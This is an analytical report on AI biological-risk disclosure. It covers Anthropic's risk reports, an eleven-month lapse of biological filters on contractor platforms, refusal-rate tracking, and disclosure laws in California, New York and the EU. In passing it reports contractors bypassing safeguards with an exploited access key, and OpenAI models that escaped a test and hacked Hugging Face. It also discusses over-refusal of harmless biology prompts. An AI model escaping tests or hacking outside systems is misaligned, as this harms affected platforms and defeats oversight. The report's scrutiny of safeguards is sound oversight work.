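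### How a risk report differs from a model report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months instead of with each new model. Each report covers every model the company offers to the public on a set date, plus some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must also describe the safeguards in operation and how well they work, judge the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose any departures from the practices described in the previous report. The policy also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals are not hard commitments.

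The August report runs to 186 pages and covers the period up to July 15. In it, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company does not plan to release. Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic publishes model reports when it releases models, so readers might never have learned about Model 2 from one. But the policy's rule on internal models is weak for ChemBio. Anthropic must cover an internal model that greatly increases the risks from misalignment (roughly, an AI acting against its developers' intentions) or from automated research. It doesn't have to cover one just because the model is more capable in biology.

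A risk report can also put numbers on a danger that a model report only describes. For attacks with new biological weapons, Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident. Multiplying the highest figures gives the risk from one group:

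0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The lowest figures give 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times as high, which would be consistent with about ten such groups. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that several of the inputs look too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. He could say which inputs he disputed because Anthropic published them.

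### What Anthropic removed, and who saw it

The policy allows redactions for legal reasons, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, which are much the same grounds as in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme. It doesn't rule out other grounds. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a short reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, also receive the report.

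The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. A model could therefore cross both of Anthropic's biological thresholds without requiring a review. The Trust has been able to request a review since April 2026, but did not request one for the August report. A reviewer would have seen almost everything, and would have told the public whether the redactions were justified and whether they affected any disagreement with Anthropic's conclusions.

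Anthropic had given outsiders this kind of access before. For a pilot report in 2025, it showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) then reviewed the automated research section of the February report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. METR saw five passages that the public could not, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The review did not cover the biology section. The February report's contents list also includes an appendix that Anthropic redacted completely, including the title.

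Anthropic redacted one incident in full from its August 2026 risk report. It had Mythos 5 check the draft against internal messages, documents and code, and published the resulting review. In that review, which took 24 minutes, Mythos 5 rated the incident among the most informative about model alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but still left the incident out. The review is in the part of the report on misalignment, so the incident probably had little to do with biology. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but readers learned from the review that the missing passage was important, which they could not have learned from the redaction alone.

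### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic first released models with its current biological filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their answers for use in training. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

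Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic admitted that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with only a basic technical background. It added in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer. That job would have been good cover, because red-teamers are paid to ask harmful questions.

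The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and turned off logging, which normally gives staff a second chance to find dangerous conversations that the filters miss. The flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so when staff saw no alerts, they could not tell whether there was no misuse or the monitoring was off. The raw transcripts still existed, but staff had to know there was a reason to search them.

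In October 2024, Anthropic had described plans for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time filters, monitoring after the fact, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. Such layers are useful only if they don't all fail for the same reason. On these platforms, a single flag disabled both the filters and the monitoring, which made a rapid response unlikely because nobody was looking at the traffic. Anthropic had also planned to carefully vet any partner whose work required looser safeguards, but the contractors got looser safeguards without that vetting.

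That left the model's trained refusals, which may be a poor substitute for filters, as SecureBio found with the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the transcripts contained

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed on the platforms during those months and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. All but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming exercises:

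1,197 − 757 − 62 = 378

Staff read all 62 of the unexplained transcripts and a random 30 from red-teaming. They found a handful of conversations whose content might have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The check of the 62 is reassuring, but the check of the red-teaming transcripts is much weaker. If staff drew their 30 from the 378 flagged transcripts, they read about 8% of them. If ten of the 378 had involved someone misusing a red-teaming job, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Anthropic had named red-teaming as a route to misuse, so these transcripts most needed to be read in full. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest task for a company that had just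 had a model read the human side of 133 million exchanges.

The search also depended on what Sonnet 5 could recognise from what people had typed, so it might have missed someone who split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. Anthropic could have measured this weakness by adding disguised test conversations and counting how many the model found.

Anthropic said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The February report had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low, but it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now says that the risk in February was low rather than very low. Neither term has a published numerical definition, so readers can't tell how much less confident the company became.

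Anthropic also reported a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led it to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. These models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable at the time, which the contractors could use without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. According to Mowshowitz, the company reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

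### What the model reports had said

Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the same month the gap closed. According to *CB Threat Models*, the card listed stronger real-time filters, controls over who could be exempt from them, rewards for people who found flaws, and protection against model theft. It called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

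Each item on that list may have been accurate for the public product, but readers would have taken the list to describe how Anthropic protected the model everywhere. Tens of thousands of contractors had been using the model without the filters for most of the previous year. The claim about exemptions was the most misleading, because the contractors had been exempt by accident.

The day after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected two misspelled model names and a misattributed quotation. It disclosed only in August, in a different document, that the filters had not covered the contractors. The delay complied with Anthropic's policy, under which it generally reports such departures in the next risk report, up to six months later. That schedule is reasonable for small changes, but Anthropic should announce a failure of the main biological safeguard within days of repairing it, and link to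 the notice from every model report the failure affects.

### When launch results go out of date

Companies can also change safeguards on purpose. A model report describes the safeguards at launch, but customers may use the model for a year or more. SecureBio now measures changes to safeguards by repeating its BioTIER benchmark on models already on sale.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 experts with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts and that each prompt went through three rounds of review. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks. It should answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology, including safe questions about topics close to dangerous ones.

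| Model | Period | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5, 2026 | Steady at about 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November 2026 | 88.5% to about 80% | Slight rise, to 97–99% |

In one week, Opus 5.5 went from answering about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts to answering about 82, and it still refused almost everything hazardous. Anyone who had rejected the model in October because it blocked ordinary questions was therefore relying on an outdated result. SecureBio connects the change to a statement in Anthropic's November model report that the company had continued to reduce false alarms. Anthropic had similarly retrained Fable 5's biology filter after that model's launch, with advice from experts, so that it would block fewer harmless requests.

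More worryingly, the share of hazardous prompts that Grok 4.7 did not refuse rose from 11.5% to about 20%, or from roughly 46 prompts to 80. A refusal rate from September, when xAI launched the model, would have made it look safer in November than it was.

For both models, the change came from filters around the model. Filters probably also explain an earlier rise in the share of hazardous prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, from 46% to 74%. Companies can adjust filters without retraining the model, so safeguard results published at launch can go out of date much faster than scores for biological knowledge. Companies could repeat a refusal test every month and add the results to the model report in a dated log, like the one OpenAI already uses for corrections.

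### Contractors and vetted users

SecureBio's tracking would not have caught the gap on Anthropic's platforms because it measures what models do for ordinary users, and Anthropic's filters were running for those users. Contractors, employees and customers with trusted access may use the same model with different safeguards, which these public tests don't cover.

Trusted access also needs a different test. Of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts, 249 cover the most dangerous subjects, and 149 cover research that a verified scientist may have good reason to ask about. A version for vetted biologists should refuse the first group and answer the second, so its overall refusal rate should be much lower than the public version's. If a company published only the public version's rate, readers couldn't tell whether the trusted version still refused the 249. GovAI's proposal to assess each major way of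 offering a model separately would cover this case. Those assessments should also include routes that a company doesn't think of as products, such as the human-feedback platforms.

### Whether the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour

Mowshowitz had been sceptical about the risk reports but concluded that he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His conclusion assumes that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the public would probably still not know about the gap. Anthropic said it published partly so that other developers could look for the same fault in their own systems. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but that doesn't mean rivals have no such gaps. The next month, Anthropic disclosed suspected misuse by its users. *Anthropic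 sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes its statement that no other company had yet done so.

But the February report did not help anyone find the gap. Anthropic had not considered the platforms when it wrote the report, so even a reader with the unredacted text would have had no reason to ask about them. Outsiders had to wait eleven months for the company to notice its mistake, then about four more for it to disclose the mistake, and they still rely on its account of what the transcripts contained. The case is good evidence that Anthropic will publish an embarrassing failure once it knows about one, but it does little to show that publishing risk reports helps uncover such failures.

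Outsiders with enough access can find problems. Mowshowitz noticed in the same report that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new ways around the company's safeguards. An outside tip also revealed the contractors' misuse of the access key. An inspector could have found the filter gap with a simple check, by listing every route people use to reach the models and testing each one with a request that the filters should block. The Trust could ask for an outside review of the biology section alone, and the reviewers could recommend that Anthropic let someone run this check.

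## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters under a policy that it wrote and can change. Companies now also have legal duties to disclose. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules on advanced models on August 2, 2026, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three sets of rules cover chemical and biological weapons, but none expressly requires a company to publish a test score.

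### What each law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). All of them must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and the languages it supports. Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise their risk assessments and the results. A start-up could therefore release a very capable model without publishing anything about biological tests. The law does not cover models built only for biology.

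The assessments cover "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could contribute, for example, by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The law excludes information that people could find in much the same form without AI, so, like an uplift study, it focuses on what a model adds to existing sources.

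New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of it with California's wording. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider further publication requirements. New York could therefore issue regulations requiring companies to publish more about their tests, without passing another law.

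In the European Union, the AI Act sets general duties, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

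Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company writes a full report, called a Model Report, for the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules. The company can keep this report confidential. It publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

The table covers large developers in the two American states and signatories of the Code in the EU.

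| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of the most advanced models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations |
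| What the public gets | A safety framework; for each new model, summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | The same, but the framework must be "in detail" | Where necessary, summaries of the framework and the full report |
| What only the authorities get | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same | The full report, with all relevant results, methods and samples; incident reports |
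| When it is due | Public summaries by release; internal-use summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Full report by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| What the company may remove | Details that affect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duties, with an explanation | The same | From the public summary, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets; from the full report, only what national security law requires |
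| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than an hour's revenue, while the EU's maximum is $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. In California, only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties, and New York's law also gives private citizens no right to sue.

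According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose models went ahead as scheduled, although an amending law called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

### One test result under the three regimes

Suppose that the same $10 billion company, which has signed the Code, releases a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in California, New York and the European Union in March 2027. Before the release, the company gave 80 beginners a harmless task, planning an experiment with a common food enzyme. The 40 who had only internet search averaged 48 points out of 100. The 40 who also had a variant of the model without guardrails averaged 66. The company had decided in advance that an average of 75 would mean the model had crossed its threshold, so it concluded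 that the model had not.

In California, the company would have to publish a summary of this assessment and its results. It could probably comply by writing that it ran a study with human participants and that the results did not show the model had reached its threshold. That summary would omit both averages, the number of participants, the use of a railfree variant and the cut-off of 75. The company's framework would describe its general approach to thresholds, but wouldn't have to give the reasoning for this result.

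State officials wouldn't automatically learn more than the public. The confidential summaries they receive cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, and nothing in this study is an incident. The attorney general could ask for the details during an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

If the company redacted the scores in its published summary, it would have to explain the redaction as far as it safely could and keep the original for five years. But if it left the scores out of the summary entirely, it apparently wouldn't have redacted anything, so it would owe no explanation. The company could therefore easily avoid the most useful part of the redaction rule.

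Under New York's law, readers would see the same summary. They might learn a little more about the method, because New York requires the framework to describe in detail how the company sets and assesses its thresholds. The state's office would receive the scores only if it adopted a rule requiring them.

The EU's AI Office would see almost all the details of the study. The full report must include both averages and explain how the company ran and marked the study, how it elicited the model's best performance, and how the results compare with any human baseline. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must justify its verdict in detail and describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail, such as a new tool that made the model much more helpful to beginners.

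Europeans outside the AI Office might see no more than Californians do, because the public summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. The Code doesn't require a public summary at all if the model is at least about as safe as a suitable earlier one. Officials could therefore check the company's reasoning, but outside experts such as virologists would probably have to take it on trust.

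### What a summary can leave out

The main gap in the American laws is that a company can summarise a risk assessment without naming the tests or giving baselines and sample sizes. California's SB 53 doesn't define "summary". The legislature wrote in the law's findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the law sets no standard for test results and only encourages companies to follow industry best practice. A company could publish only its scores, or only its conclusion about the risk, and argue that either was a summary of its results.

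Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company in the example could not say that its study found no benefit from the model. But the ban has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban may also discourage detail by giving cautious lawyers a reason to delete specific numbers, which are easier to prove wrong than vague reassurances.

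The laws are stronger on when companies must publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment before publishing any results, and California's SB 53 has no general exception for experimental releases. It exempts access that a company gives others mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a company would find it hard to claim this exemption for a product open to the public.

That exemption seems to fit the human-feedback platforms that Anthropic used for training. The eleven months without filters were probably not a reportable incident in California either, because Anthropic found no resulting harm and the filter failure matches none of the law's other definitions of an incident. The Code goes further by requiring a company to update its full report if it has reason to believe that its case for a model's safety no longer holds, and near misses are one of the Code's examples. The AI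 Office might therefore have learned of such a gap even if nobody had misused it.

### How companies have complied

Anthropic prepared for SB 53 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with hacking, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, the source of its risk reports, as a separate voluntary policy. California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. Promises made only in the voluntary policy are harder to enforce, though a misleading statement about them could still break the law.

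California's law lets companies put the required summaries in a system card or model card, so companies that already published long reports had little to change. Meta and xAI disclose more than they did in early 2025, but xAI published its first card before California enacted the law. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to legislation.

OpenAI faces the most specific public allegation of a breach. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. If the allegation is right, OpenAI may have broken the rule that a company must follow its own framework. Companies can reduce their risk of breaking this rule by promising less, which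 is an unfortunate incentive in a law meant to increase disclosure.

OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported the request in August 2026 in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Enforcement

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident that month and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the state was monitoring more broadly whether AI companies complied with its laws.

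California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of deceptive safety statements and public nuisance. The case is about hacking, so it probably won't settle how much a company must disclose about a biological test, but it could make companies more careful about what they say in the safety sections of their model reports.

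The EU can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Companies with the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. No fine seems to have followed by early December.

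Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes two ways for outsiders to help start a case: a complaint tool open to any person or organisation, and a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies. Gao also quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

The AI Office's main weakness may be a shortage of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs had wanted 100 in the Office's AI safety unit alone. To judge the results it receives, the Office needs biologists who can tell a good test from a bad one. It has gained some of this expertise by hiring a group of organisations, including SecureBio (2026), to develop biological threat evaluations.

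### Attempts to override the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order as part of a growing conflict between the states and the federal government. The order does not repeal either law, since that would take an act of Congress or a successful challenge in court.

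When Hochul signed the RAISE amendments in March 2026, no federal law covered advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Neither Congress nor a court seems to have overridden the two state laws since. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If a federal law replaced the state duties with a vaguer one, American readers would again depend on voluntary reports. A federal law that required companies to name their tests and report baselines and sample sizes would provide details that neither state requires.

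### GovAI's proposals for the EU

On October 19, 2026, GovAI published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a plan by Sudarshan, Kara, van der Merwe and colleagues for improving biological risk reports. The paper identifies three problems. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so officials struggle to compare their results. Most evaluations cover the ordinary public product, while trusted access and other settings where the risk may differ get less consistent attention. The AI Office has little information about how companies monitor and respond to worrying biological findings, before or after release.

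The plan has nine recommendations and five priorities. Companies would:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up processes for monitoring models after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents;
- report how well safeguards work and how well they withstand attempts at misuse;
- state which response follows when a model reaches each capability threshold;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

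A standard format would make the most difference to human uplift studies, because companies could no longer choose the most flattering measure. A company could describe the same result from the enzyme study as a gain of 18 points or as scores 1.4 times as high. To compare that result with another company's study, readers would need the average score and size of each group, and the maximum possible score.

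With 40 people in each group, and scores that typically varied by 20 points around the average, the margin of error on the gain would be:

1.96 × √(20² ÷ 40 + 20² ÷ 40) ≈ 8.8 points

The true gain could then plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 27 points. With ten people in each group, as in Anthropic's 2025 study, the margin would be about 17.5 points, so the true gain could be almost zero even if the measured gain were still 18. If companies had been required to report the maximum score, it would also have been obvious that Anthropic's fivefold threshold was probably out of reach.

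To make their results comparable, companies would have to use some of the same tasks as well as the same reporting format, because tasks differ in difficulty. Eighteen points on an enzyme plan may represent a very different amount of help from 18 points on a cell-growing plan.

The proposals mainly cover what companies tell the AI Office, so the public would benefit only if companies also put the standard fields in their public summaries. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised Code. GovAI belongs to the group that the Office hired to work on biological threats, which gives it relevant knowledge but also a reason to favour a larger role for evaluations.

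### Whether the law should prescribe a format

California deliberately avoided detailed rules in SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

There is a good case for not naming specific tests in law, because testing methods change faster than laws. If a law had named a virology test in early 2025, companies might still have to report the single-answer version that failed to show the difference between OpenAI's o3 and o1. The Code's chairs suggested reviewing it about every two years, but OpenAI's biological tests changed considerably in the 18 months between its reports on o3 and GPT-6.2. California's SB 53 requires an annual review, but only of the definitions of who and what the law applies to.

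Fixed lists of required tests also encourage companies to do the minimum. A company that must report five named tests has a reason to train its models for those five and to drop an expensive sixth that might reveal more. Its lawyers may advise against publishing anything that isn't on the list.

These arguments are much stronger against a list of required tests than against a list of facts to report about each test. A law could let companies choose their methods but require them to report the kind of facts that STREAM lists for benchmarks, such as the sample size, the baseline and which safeguards were on. Those facts were as relevant to OpenAI's uplift study in 2024 as they are to the newest simulated laboratory tasks. If a listed fact didn't apply to a new kind of test, the company could say why.

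Vague rules also encourage companies to disclose as little as possible, as the two-sentence summary of the enzyme study shows. Under the Code, the confidential report should already include many of these facts, although the Code doesn't require any particular test. When the EU revises the Code, it could add the facts that are harmless to publish, such as the number of participants and the control group's score, to the public summary. New York may be able to act sooner, because its office can propose the same requirement by regulation.
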